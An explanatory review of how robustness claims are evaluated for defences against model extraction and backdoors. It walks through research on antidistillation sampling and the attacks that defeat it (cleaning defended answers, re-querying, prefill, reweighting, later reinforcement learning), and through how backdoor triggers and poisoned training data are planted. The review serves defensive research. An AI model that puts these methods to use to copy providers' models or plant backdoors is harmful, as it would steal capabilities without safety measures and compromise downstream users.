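# Measuring robustness claims for defences against model extraction and backdoors

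## Model extraction, backdoors and what a robustness claim says

In a model extraction attack, an outsider uses a machine-learning model's answers to build a copy of it. In a backdoor attack, someone plants behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. For example, a spam filter with a backdoor might work well but let through every message that contains one odd phrase.

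Researchers have proposed many defences against model extraction and backdoors. In *SoK*, a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) collected 183 papers on backdoor defences alone, nearly all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. Many defences in both fields looked strong when published but failed later, when another group designed an attack specifically against them. The same had already happened in research on adversarial examples (inputs with small alterations that make a classifier err). In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) cut the accuracy of several defended classifiers to near zero. Whether such a failure exposes a careless experiment or a more basic problem depends on what researchers claim when they call their defence robust.

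### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction can target a model's parameters or its abilities. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the older sense in its taxonomy of attacks, in which an attacker queries a hosted model to learn its architecture and parameters. For a small model, this can require only algebra. A logistic regression with d input features returns a probability p for which log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b. An attacker who sees exact probabilities therefore needs only d + 1 suitable inputs, which give d + 1 linear equations that can be solved for the weights w and the constant b.

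Neural networks are harder to extract. Two networks with different parameters can compute the same function, and no set of answers can then tell them apart. NIST cites work showing that exact extraction is impossible. Even extracting a functionally equivalent copy, one that gives the same output on every input, is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

Neither result should much reassure the provider of a large language model, because a thief can copy the model's abilities without obtaining its parameters. The thief can do this by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make small, cheap versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls distillation adversarial in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* when it relies on covert or indirect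 access, often in breach of the provider's terms. The Forum worries mainly that a student will pick up the teacher's abilities without its safety measures.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, divide an extraction attack into four stages. The attacker first collects prompts. These may come from a fixed pool of existing questions, which in this benchmark mixes real chat requests with public sets of mathematics, science and common-sense problems. The attacker may also generate prompts by expanding a few seeds with templates and follow-up questions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe attacks that use earlier answers to choose more informative queries, which reduces the number needed.

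Next the attacker submits each prompt q to the teacher and records the answer y. If the teacher writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning is especially valuable to the attacker, because the student then learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*). Providers of reasoning models therefore tend to hide or summarise the reasoning.

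The attacker then trains the student on pairs (q, r), where r is either y exactly as received or y after the attacker has cleaned, filtered or paraphrased it. The attacker's freedom to change y matters a good deal for any defence that works by altering y. In the simplest case, supervised fine-tuning, the attacker adjusts the parameters of a smaller existing model until the recorded answers become likely responses to the recorded prompts. Other attacks also use the student's own attempts, for instance by training it to prefer the teacher's answer to its own. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of attacks, the teacher is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the student is one with 8 billion, and the attacker has 1,000 queries.

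The attack ends with a test of the student on prompts outside the training set. Capability is how well the student solves tasks; fidelity is how closely its answers resemble the teacher's. The two can come apart. When Liu and colleagues ran six attacks under matched conditions, an attack called Model Leeching, which strips the teacher's replies down to the bare answer before training, gave a student with an average accuracy of 61.05 per cent. That was a hair below the best of the six, yet its fidelity was the lowest of all, 0.073 on a text-similarity score. An attack called QEDKS, which trains on full replies, had the highest fidelity, 0.349, and a lower accuracy, 59.10 per cent. Anyone who judged by resemblance alone would have written the Model Leeching student off as a failed copy. (The student was a competent model before the attack, so not all of that accuracy is loot.)

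### Planting a backdoor

Most backdoor attacks begin with the training data. The attacker adds a trigger to M of the N training examples, which gives a poisoning rate of M/N in Abad and colleagues' notation. Rates of 1 and 5 per cent are the most common in the literature. The developer then trains the model without knowing that some of the examples have been altered. Later the attacker, or someone acting for the attacker, gives the trained model an input containing the trigger. The attacker therefore needs some control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, and NIST knows of no other class of attack that requires both.

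In BadNets, one of the 2017 attacks that started the field, the attacker added a small patch to training images as a trigger and changed their labels. For example, a picture of a lorry and a picture of a chair both get the patch and the label "bird", so the model learns to associate the patch with birds. Researchers call this a dirty-label attack. Its weakness is that anyone who looks through the data may notice a lorry labelled "bird".

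A clean-label attack leaves every label correct, so the attacker adds the patch only to pictures of birds. The model can already learn the label from the birds themselves, so training gives the patch less weight, and these attacks typically need more poisoned examples. There may also be too few pictures to poison. In CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes, an attacker who poisons every picture in one class reaches a poisoning rate of only 1 per cent. Still, both NIST and Abad and colleagues regard the clean-label setting as more realistic, because attackers can often choose what they submit but not how others label it, as with files sent to a malware-scanning service.

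Besides patches, researchers have used triggers such as faint patterns blended over a whole image, sunglasses worn in front of a face-recognition system, and particular words or sentences in text. A static trigger is the same in every input, while a dynamic one changes from input to input. A supplier can also insert a backdoor without tampering with the training data, by altering the training code or the model's parameters directly, and then publish the model for others to download.

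Attack success rate and clean accuracy describe the outcome of a backdoor attack. The attack success rate is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fires. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attacker wants both to be high, since a model that does badly on ordinary inputs may fail the developer's routine tests and never reach a user.

### Where the defences act

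A provider can try to stop extraction by monitoring prompts. Query detectors are trained on ordinary traffic and flag streams of prompts that differ from it. They can't detect what an attacker does with the answers, and they sometimes flag honest customers by mistake. The false-positive rate measures how often they do so.

Other defences, called output perturbation, alter a model's answers so that they still serve users but teach less to a student, meaning a model trained on them. Antidistillation sampling is a well-known example. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution. Antidistillation sampling uses a small stand-in student to estimate which tokens would raise the loss (error) of a student trained on them, and shifts the distribution towards those tokens. A parameter sets the strength of the shift, and a stronger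 shift makes the answers worse for everyone.

A provenance signal is a statistical mark in the teacher's answers. It does not prevent copying, but a student trained on the marked text is meant to inherit the mark, so that the provider can later recognise the student. Lineage verification has the same purpose but does not change the answers. The provider gives a suspect model diagnostic prompts and checks whether it agrees with the teacher more than unrelated models do. Liu and colleagues rightly decline to combine these families of defences into one score. If a student inherits the mark perfectly and loses no ability, provenance has succeeded, but the same student would be a complete failure for output perturbation. Providers also limit request rates, monitor accounts and enforce their terms of service, which Libon and colleagues treat as limits on the attacker's budget.

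Abad and colleagues sort backdoor defences by when the defender acts. Before training, the defender can search the data for suspicious examples and remove them. During training, the defender can change the procedure, for instance by training several models on separate slices of the data and combining their votes, so that a few poisoned examples reach only a few of the models. After training, the defender has a model that may already contain a backdoor, and can try to reconstruct the trigger, inspect the parameters, retrain or prune the model, or screen inputs as they arrive. Nearly 60 per cent of the surveyed defences act after training and 33 per cent act during it.

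Each of these methods relies on some regularity in the attacks its designers had in mind. According to NIST, cleaning the data works better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of it. Trigger reconstruction generally assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern in a fixed place. Query detection assumes that extraction traffic looks unusual, and output perturbation tends to assume that the student will learn from the text as delivered. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. An attack designed or tuned in this way against the defence under test is called adaptive. A passive attacker proceeds as if no defence existed.

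### From measurements to a claim

A claim that a defence is robust is a prediction about attacks that nobody has tried yet. The claim needs limits, because an attacker who can do anything will win. An attacker who can steal the parameters from the provider's servers, for example, doesn't need distillation. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for these limits to be stated as a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and should keep secret at most something small and replaceable, such as a key. They argue that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

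For extraction, Libon and colleagues describe capabilities with a query budget (how many calls the attacker may make), a data budget (how many distinct prompts the attacker has) and an interface profile (what the service accepts as input, how it processes an answer before sending it, and what it returns). The two budgets are separate because an attacker with few good prompts may still send each one to the teacher several times. Computation on the attacker's own machines counts as unlimited, since no provider can restrict it. For backdoors, the corresponding items are the poisoning rate, control over labels, and access to code or parameters. The statement should also include the defender's resources, especially the supply of clean examples that many defences need.

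Now write T for the set of attacks that the threat model allows, D for the defence, and success(a, D) for the attack success rate of attack a against that defence. The robustness claim is:

**for every attack a in T, success(a, D) ≤ e**

where e is a stated rate, say 5 per cent. In the backdoor case, success(a, D) is a share of triggered inputs. In extraction a single attempt is a whole training run, so the evaluator has to define the goal, for example a student that gains at least nine-tenths of the accuracy it would have gained from unprotected answers. If the defence is a provenance signal, the goal must also include escaping the detector. The claim needs a companion about usefulness as well: nobody can distil a teacher that refuses every request, and a classifier that answers at random has no working backdoor.

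Let W be the worst case, the least upper bound on the success rates of all attacks in T. The claim is then that W ≤ e. An evaluator tests attacks a₁ to aₙ from T and takes the highest success rate among them, M. Since M ≤ W, the tests give only a lower bound on W, but the claim needs an upper bound. Even if every tested attack fails, establishing that upper bound requires a separate argument that no other attack in T does better.

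For adversarial examples, Uesato and colleagues analyse the adversarial risk L, the average loss when every input undergoes the worst alteration that the threat model permits. Researchers usually cannot compute that alteration, so they run a particular attack f and report the loss under it, L̂(f). Any attack gives a lower bound, L̂(f) ≤ L. The gap L − L̂(f), which Uesato and colleagues call the model's obscurity to the attack, is the additional loss that f failed to find. Error on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the true error, but L̂(f) is biased downwards, and its value does not show how large the bias is.

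Running more trials makes a measured rate more precise, but only for the attack under test. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, a measured rate of 5 per cent has a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way over 1,000 trials, and about 0.14 over 100,000. Random trials are also a poor guide to rare failures, which an attacker will search for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of showing any failure.

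In a made-up example, a team builds a tool that removes backdoors from image classifiers, and claims that an attacker who controls up to 1 per cent of the training data will succeed at most 5 per cent of the time. The team tests three standard attacks, which succeed 1, 2 and 5 per cent of the time, and reports 5. A year later another group notices that the tool looks for a trigger in a fixed place, and builds an attack whose trigger moves around. This attack stays within the 1 per cent limit and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The original measurements were correct and repeatable, but the claim was false on the day of publication because W was at least 80 all along. The tests underestimated W by at least 75 percentage points, and by more if a stronger attack exists. They supported only the much narrower claim that these three attacks succeed at most 5 per cent of the time.

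If the defence and the threat model stay the same, testing another attack can raise M but never lower it. A defence therefore looks most robust when its results are first published, before outsiders have had time to study it. The attacks available then are also a poor sample. Carlini and colleagues note that existing attacks and their settings were developed against earlier defences, and may do badly against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength. Worse, if the designers adjust a defence until the standard attacks fail, they may have optimised against those attacks without improving the true worst case, which is how Uesato and colleagues explain much of what they found.

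On backdoors, Abad and colleagues found that papers typically test between one and five attacks, and that the five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. They count about 58 per cent of the defences as considering an adaptive attacker, with roughly 67 per cent at security conferences and 55 per cent at AI conferences. They must be using "consider" broadly, because they write in their introduction that tests against attackers who know the defence are almost absent. On extraction, Libon and colleagues list seven recent studies of output perturbation that all assume an attacker who sends each prompt to the teacher once and trains on whatever comes back. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier work.

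Failed attacks are a reason for more confidence in a defence if capable people who know the defence have tried hard to break it. For most defences this is the only reason available, since NIST observes that most mitigations in this field rest on their appearing to work in practice. How far confidence should rise depends on how hard the attackers tried, which M does not record.

Disagreement over the threat model T can also keep a verdict changing. An attack from outside the threat model is evidence about the defence's practical value but, as Carlini and colleagues insist, does not refute the claim. If a paper states no threat model, critics and defenders can both be right about different sets of attacks. Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with the dataset, models and training method of its original evaluation. They could make the defence look effective or nearly useless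 by changing how the attacker cleans the answers, how many queries the attacker may send, and whether the attacker may dictate the first word of the teacher's reply.

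## Experiments that attack a single extraction defence

Several attacks on extraction defences clean up the defended model's answers before the student trains on them. Researchers encountered such attacks in work on image classifiers before anyone tried to protect a language model's reasoning.

### The first round, on classifiers

In 2019 Juuti and colleagues published PRADA, a query detector that *Antidistillation is Cheap* still cites as a way to recognise extraction. PRADA measures the distances between a client's queries. For ordinary images, these distances tend to form a bell curve, but attackers at the time made many of their queries by slightly altering earlier ones, which distorted the curve.

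A classifier often returns a probability for each class. In *Prediction Poisoning* (2020), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz altered these probabilities, within a limit on the distortion, so that a student model trained on them would adjust its parameters in a wrong direction. Chen and colleagues responded in 2023 with D-DAE, an attack that first identifies the kind of alteration the provider uses and then trains a separate model to restore the original probabilities. A year later, Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard to counter this kind of restoration by altering the probabilities so that they reveal as little as possible about the originals.

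By 2024 some defenders of classifiers were planning for an attacker who cleans the model's answers before training a copy on them, but tests of the first defences for language models mostly went back to using an attacker who trains on the answers unchanged.

### How antidistillation sampling works

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) also tries to mislead a student model's training. Because a language model's customers usually receive only text, the defence has to change the text itself. Savani and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and other groups now use it as a standard target.

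Suppose the teacher has written part of an answer and must choose the next token x. The provider doesn't know what student the thief will train, so it uses a stand-in, the proxy student, with parameters θ. Let ℓ(θ) be the proxy's loss on a task that the provider wants to protect, such as solving mathematics problems. If the thief trained the proxy on x, one small training step of size η would move its parameters to θ + η∇log p(x; θ), where p(x; θ) is the probability that the proxy gives to x. The harm done by that step is

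**Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(x; θ)) − ℓ(θ)**

A positive Δ(x) means that learning from x makes a student worse at the task. The provider wants the teacher to use such tokens more often, but computing Δ directly would require a separate gradient and loss measurement for every token in the vocabulary, at every step of every answer.

Savani and colleagues avoid this cost with a bit of calculus. For a small η, Δ(x)/η is close to the inner product of two gradients, g = ∇ℓ(θ) and ∇log p(x; θ). This inner product is also the rate at which log p(x; θ) changes when θ moves in the direction g. It can therefore be estimated from two copies of the proxy:

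**Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε**

Since g points in the direction in which the loss rises, θ + εg is a slightly damaged copy of the proxy. A token scores highly if the damaged copy is more likely to write it than the intact copy is. The provider computes g once and afterwards only has to run both copies alongside the teacher. If p_T(x) is the teacher's own probability for x and τ is the sampling temperature, the defended teacher draws its next token from

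**p̃(x) ∝ exp(log p_T(x)/τ + λΔ̂(x))**

The strength parameter is λ, and at λ = 0 the teacher samples as usual.

The same λ has a larger effect when the teacher's probability is spread over several tokens. Suppose τ = 1 and the penalty term favours token B over token A by 0.5, which multiplies B's relative weight by about 1.65. If the teacher gives A a probability of 0.50 and B 0.40, B's weight rises to 0.66 and B becomes the likelier choice. If the teacher gives A 0.95 and B 0.04, B's weight rises only to about 0.07, and A remains much likelier. Antidistillation sampling therefore has most of its effect where several continuations are plausible, such as at the start of a chain of reasoning.

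### The original result

Savani and colleagues used a DeepSeek teacher with 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen proxy and a Llama student with 3 billion each. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the experiment also tested whether tokens chosen to harm one model would harm another. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, which is harder.

The baseline was an undefended teacher sampled at a higher temperature, which adds random errors to its answers. This pushed the student below its pre-distillation accuracy only once the teacher's own accuracy had fallen to 20 per cent. Antidistillation sampling did so with the teacher still at 70 per cent. When Libon and colleagues reproduced the trade-off on GSM8K, accuracy fell by about 20 per cent for the teacher and about 40 per cent for the student.

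A teacher accuracy of 70 per cent overstates how usable the output would be to a customer. In one published sample, from a setting where the teacher scores about 71 per cent, the reasoning about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber", then contains an apology that its role is to provide XML-RPC requests, before a correct worked solution. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also reports correct answers with incoherent reasoning, sometimes in the wrong language, and argues that evaluations should also score whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

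Such visible damage can also help an attacker, who learns that the answers need cleaning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes a defence that explicitly limits how detectable its changes may be. Libon and colleagues point out that this addresses whether an attacker can recognise the defence, not whether the attacker can break it.

### Cleaning, asking again and choosing the first word

In the terms of Libon and colleagues' threat model, the original experiment assumed D = 5,231 prompts (a 70 per cent share of GSM8K) and a query budget Q equal to D, so each prompt went to the teacher once. The interface profile P was minimal, with the attacker sending a prompt and receiving text. Libon and colleagues kept that setup, chose five values of λ at which the teacher stays at or above 70 per cent accuracy, and then changed the attacker.

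Libon and colleagues first tried deleting repeated text from the defended answers before training, which needs no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. Defended answers often contain long runs of repeated nonsense, because once a language model starts repeating itself, another repetition becomes more likely. When *Antidistillation is Cheap* reproduced the defence with a different teacher, about 10 per cent of the answers contained repetition loops and 19 per cent had no final answer. Before cleaning, the stronger settings of the defence had left the student less accurate than it was without distillation. After cleaning, the student finished above that level at all five strengths.

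The attacker had the same prompts, number of calls and interface as in the original experiment, so a difference in access does not explain this result. The original evaluation overstated the protection even under the access conditions it tested.

A more elaborate cleaner worked even better. Libon and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a commercial language model, to mark noisy tokens for deletion. The model could only delete text, so it couldn't add its own mathematics to the training data. Combined with deleting repeats, this reduced the student's loss of accuracy to roughly the teacher's own, so a provider would lower its customers' accuracy by about one point for each point it took from the student's. Discarding every answer with a wrong final result helped only marginally, and removing words to which the student assigned low probability made the results worse when combined with deleting repeats.

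Next they let the attacker repeat a question after a wrong answer. With Q fixed at D, this made little difference, because each repeat used a call that could have gone to a new prompt. With Q = 2D, the student recovered almost all the accuracy it would have had from ordinary sampling at the three weakest strengths. Depending on Q, the same defence can reduce the student's accuracy by 40 per cent or by only a few per cent.

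Libon and colleagues limit the attacker's queries to what they call the matched-utility budget, because an attacker allowed enough queries might break any defence. The defence makes some answers wrong, so an honest customer who needs a right answer will sometimes have to retry. Libon and colleagues estimate how many calls such a customer makes per prompt and give the attacker the same number. A stronger defence forces more retries and so gives the attacker a larger budget. At the higher strengths tested, the attacker achieved near-complete recovery with this budget. The curve is interpolated from other measurements, and the estimate leaves out prompts that the teacher failed in all 16 attempts, which makes the budget smaller than it should be.

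One weakness is that both the attacker and the imagined customer have to know when an answer is wrong. GSM8K comes with an answer key, but an attacker collecting legal arguments or software design advice would have none and would need another way to decide which questions to ask again. Asking again would probably help less in those cases. Deleting repeats would still work, since it doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer.

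Finally, Libon and colleagues used prefill, a feature of some services that lets a customer write the beginning of the model's reply. They started every reply with a single ordinary word, which raised student accuracy by about 5 percentage points at every query budget, on top of the gains from cleaning and asking again. At the larger budgets, the student recovered nearly everything at all five strengths.

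The sampling rule explains why one word matters so much. Fixing the opening makes the teacher more certain about what comes next, which Libon and colleagues confirmed by measuring the entropy (spread) of its next-token probabilities. Near-ties in probability between tokens become rarer, so the penalty term changes the teacher's preferred token less often. The reasoning therefore stays closer to what an undefended teacher would have written, and more of it is correct.

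This last attack applies only where the provider offers prefill. DeepSeek does, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A claim that antidistillation sampling resists distillation could therefore become false if a provider adds a feature such as prefill, even if the defence itself doesn't change.

Libon and colleagues didn't try to find the strongest attack. They used one set of problems and one combination of teacher, proxy and student, and they didn't test interfaces that return token probabilities or summarise the reasoning. Their experiments are good evidence that the original verdict was too favourable, but they don't show how a different defence would perform in the same tests.

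### The distillation game

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts, queries and text the same and changed only how much each answer counted in the student's training.

They describe the contest as a game in which the provider moves first. It starts from an undefended teacher π_ref and releases a defended one, π_rel. The student then chooses π_eff, the mix of answers it effectively trains on. A value function v(x, y) measures how much the student gains from answer y to prompt x. The game is

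**min over π_rel, then max over π_eff, of the average of v(x, y)**

The provider must keep the released teacher within a distance ε of the original, which limits how much quality it can sacrifice. The student must keep its mix within a distance ρ of what the provider released. Allouah and colleagues measure both distances by average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Under this measure the student can't give weight to an answer that the released teacher would never produce, so it can select among the teacher's answers but can't add new ones. At ρ = 0 the student is passive.

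Their Theorem 3.1 gives the best move for each side when the other side's choice is fixed:

**student: π_eff(y | x) ∝ π_rel(y | x) · exp(ηv(x, y))**

**teacher: π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−λv(x, y))**

The student should multiply the weight of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its value, and the teacher should do the reverse. The constants η and λ depend on the budgets, and larger budgets allow stronger reweighting. Each formula assumes the opponent's strategy is fixed, so the two don't solve the whole game. Allouah and colleagues prove separately that an optimal pair of strategies exists, but their experiments use the one-sided formulas.

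The rules require a measure of how valuable an answer is. Allouah and colleagues approximate this value by how much a small training step on the answer would reduce the student's loss on the target task. Using this value in the teacher's rule gives the principle behind antidistillation sampling. The defence then uses the value to shift the teacher's probability away from useful answers, and the attack uses the same value to shift the student's training back towards them.

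In practice, the student scores the answers in each small batch during training. With η = 1, three answers with scores of 0, 1 and 2 would get 9, 24 and 67 per cent of the weight, whereas a passive student would weight them equally. A trace (the written-out reasoning) that just repeats one word doesn't help the student learn arithmetic, so it gets a low score and very little weight, even without a rule to detect repetition.

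Allouah and colleagues used the same three models as Savani and colleagues. They compared antidistillation sampling with their own defence, Product-of-Experts, at settings that leave the teacher similarly accurate. They averaged each result over three training runs.

| Task | Defence | Teacher accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.00× |
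| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.00× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.85× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.33× |

Against antidistillation sampling, the adaptive student's accuracy is about 50 per cent higher in relative terms than the passive student's on both GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, this is a gain of about 17 percentage points. Against Product-of-Experts, the relative gain is 26 per cent on GSM8K and 44 per cent on MATH. The MATH figures deserve less weight because even the student of an undefended teacher reaches only 15 per cent accuracy, and differences between training runs are large relative to the effects.

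In the control rows, which have no defence, reweighting makes almost no difference. It should help there too if it were just a better way to train, so the gain in the other rows comes from undoing the defence.

To score an answer, the adaptive student, unlike a passive one, must measure its loss on the target task, for example on a held-out set of problems. This is fairly easy for school mathematics, where such problems are plentiful, but harder for an attacker who wants a broad set of abilities and has no good test for many of them.

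Allouah and colleagues also tested whether crude filtering would work as well. They dropped every answer that contained an unexpected script or a token repeated more than eight times in a row, and trained a passive student on the rest. Filtering raised its accuracy by about 2.6 points for antidistillation sampling and 5.5 for Product-of-Experts. The adaptive student, trained on the unfiltered answers, still beat these filtered students by about 16 and 13 points. Libon and colleagues had success with simple cleaning, but they deleted the noise inside an answer and kept the rest. Dropping a whole answer also discards any sound reasoning around the noise, which probably explains much of the difference.

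The right value of λ also depends on the proxy model, so a provider can't copy λ from a paper and expect the published trade-off. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the proxy with a smaller model from the same family, the teacher fell from 82 per cent to 21 per cent at the same λ. They had to retune λ for a meaningful comparison, and the adaptive student then still beat the passive one by about 12 points.

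### Why the measured leakage is a lower bound

Allouah and colleagues call their leakage figures a lower bound because they restricted their attacker to reweighting. It doesn't choose prompts, send extra queries or rewrite anything. A more capable attacker could do all of those things, but it could also just reweight, so its best result can't be worse than the restricted attacker's, apart from the error in estimating an average from a few training runs.

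The 52 per cent for antidistillation sampling therefore shows that the passive result of 34 per cent was misleading, but a student may be able to recover more than the 49 per cent reported for Product-of-Experts.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that earlier studies, including those of Libon and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues, measure the student as soon as distillation ends. A company that steals reasoning data would probably continue training the student, which is one reason to expect better attacks. One way to continue is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

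Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent relative to its normal level. Each student was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Right after distillation, the defence seemed to work. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two weaker settings had almost caught up with a student trained on undefended answers. They also did better than a student given only reinforcement learning, so the defended answers had still taught them something useful. At the strongest setting, the harm to the student persisted, but the teacher had become so inaccurate that it had little useful ability left to extract.

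A likely explanation is that accuracy measured on one attempt misses part of what the student has learned. If the student can now solve a problem once in fifty tries, its accuracy on that problem is only 2 per cent, but reinforcement learning can make that rare success common. In experiments without a defence, Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation was particularly good at widening the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts. It seems plausible that training on defended answers keeps some of this effect, although the experiment doesn't isolate it.

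The student is tiny and the teacher has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result needs repeating at a larger scale. Reinforcement learning also requires a lot of computation from the attacker. Libon and colleagues' accounting leaves this out, which is more reasonable if the attacker is a rich company than if it is someone with one graphics card. Still, Javaheri and colleagues favoured the defence by letting it reduce the teacher's accuracy by at least 10 per cent, in relative terms, in every setting they tried. They think even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

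### Product-of-Experts

Product-of-Experts follows from the same theorem with a cheaper measure of value. An answer counts as valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than a small proxy student does, since such answers may carry skills that the proxy lacks. Substituting this into the teacher's rule gives a weighted blend of the two models:

**π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1−γ) · π_stu(y | x)^γ**

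Here π_stu is the proxy, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets its influence. The provider applies the rule one token at a time, because blending over complete answers would be impractical. The rule changes little where the two models agree. Suppose instead that the teacher gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, while the proxy gives the reverse. At γ = 0.5, the tokens become equally likely. At γ = 0.65, the setting in the GSM8K results above, B's probability rises to about 0.6.

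The blend runs the proxy once per token, whereas antidistillation sampling runs it twice. This helps explain why the blend is faster. On GSM8K, generating an answer took 1.64 times as long with the blend as with no defence, and 2.93 times as long with antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues also had a Claude model score traces from 1 to 5 on whether a person could check each step, and Product-of-Experts received more high scores. A human rater who scored 30 traces without knowing their origin agreed fairly well with the model. The sample was small, but the difference fits the design, since the blend favours text to which both models assign high probability.

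Judging a defence includes checking whether the reasoning stays readable, because a defence can appear to work very well by destroying it. Ma and colleagues reported that rewriting the teacher's traces after generation cut student accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7 to 8.6 per cent, while teacher accuracy rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues examined the published data and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. Traces that short are of little use to someone trying to copy the model, or to a customer who wants to check the working.

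Even by its designers' own figures, Product-of-Experts offers only modest protection. It lowers the teacher's GSM8K score by about 6 points and an adaptive student's by about 7. With antidistillation sampling, both scores fall by about 5. Libon and colleagues, using a different method, found a similar trade-off for antidistillation sampling after careful cleaning. Product-of-Experts is the better of the two defences because it needs less compute and leaves better reasoning. But the attacker it was tested against only used reweighting, with a measure of value that matches antidistillation sampling more closely than it matches the Product-of-Experts blend. An attack designed for Product-of-Experts might well do better.

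### A defence that tests itself

In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay try to avoid the obvious damage by changing the style of the reasoning while mostly keeping the answer correct. Their defence uses steering vectors, which a provider adds to a model's internal activations as the model writes. To make each vector, they collect ordinary and stylised answers to the same 200 problems and take the average difference in activations.

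The teacher writes each altered answer in one of four styles: loose think-aloud notes, an irrelevant digression before the answer, a wrong method that it later corrects, or dense jargon. The system picks a style for each request so that an attacker can't learn to remove a single pattern. Only users whom a detector has flagged as malicious receive the altered answers, which greatly eases the usual trade-off between protection and quality.

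With a mixture of styles, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 9 to just over 11 per cent for three of the four students, and by only about 6 to 7 per cent for the strongest. Ngo and Chattopadhyay then attacked their own work, which few designers of these defences had done.

The first attacker used DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that replaces words and reorders sentences. It failed to restore the student's accuracy. This is a weak test because the defence acts on the structure of the reasoning, while DIPPER mostly changes the surface text. For example, paraphrasing a digression about cooking doesn't remove it.

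The second attacker, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, did much better. It received a general instruction to remove irrelevant material, keep the facts and calculations, and write plainly, but no information about the four styles. Its rewritten answers were once again easy to distil. Those from the wordier styles became especially good training material, apparently because they contained more detail once the clutter was gone. Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge that a capable rewriter can substantially undermine the defence.

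This attacker was arguably too strong. The rewriter has 14 billion parameters and the teacher only 12 billion, so the attacker already has a model of about the teacher's size. The instruction told the rewriter not to recompute anything, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay noticed that it could alter the chain of thought. The student may therefore have learned partly from the rewriter. Training another student on the rewriter's own solutions to the same problems would show how much. Libon and colleagues guarded against this by letting their outside model only delete text, or by using the student itself to rephrase.

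This objection limits what we can conclude from the experiment about a thief facing a far more capable teacher, but it doesn't change the result against the defence as tested. Tidying up a solution is also generally easier than finding one, so a rewriter weaker than the teacher might be enough.

In other respects the attackers were too weak. They took only one version of each answer. Because the style is chosen at random, a second request may return a less damaging version, which a thief could keep instead. The two attacks also leave out reweighting and further reinforcement learning, both of which had worked against antidistillation sampling.

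The larger gap is that Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume a detector rather than test one. They did simulate a detector that misses some of the thief's requests, by altering only a fraction of the training answers. The student did much worse only when they altered at least 75 per cent of the answers. At 50 per cent or below, it did about as well as with no defence. A thief who can get half of the requests past the detector, perhaps by spreading them over many accounts, wouldn't need a rewriter.

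## Experiments that attack a single backdoor defence

A provider defending against extraction acts first, and the attacker then works with the answers the model returns. With backdoors, the attacker usually plants the behaviour before the defender examines the data or the model, and may have designed it to get past the usual checks.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that those checks need assumptions about the data or the attack, because detecting poisoned examples is otherwise ill-defined. For example, if all the lorries in a set of photographs belong to one company and carry its logo, a model trained on the set will link the logo to lorries, much as a backdoored model links a patch to birds. The statistics alone don't show which link was planted.

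### Poisoned examples as a separate cluster

A neural network turns an image into a series of lists of numbers, one for each layer. Defenders usually look at the last list before the output, called the latent representation. The network has to give the same answer for the patched lorry falsely labelled "bird" as for real birds, but it uses the wheels and the patch to do so, rather than wings and a beak. The latent representations of such pictures therefore tend to lie apart from those of real birds.

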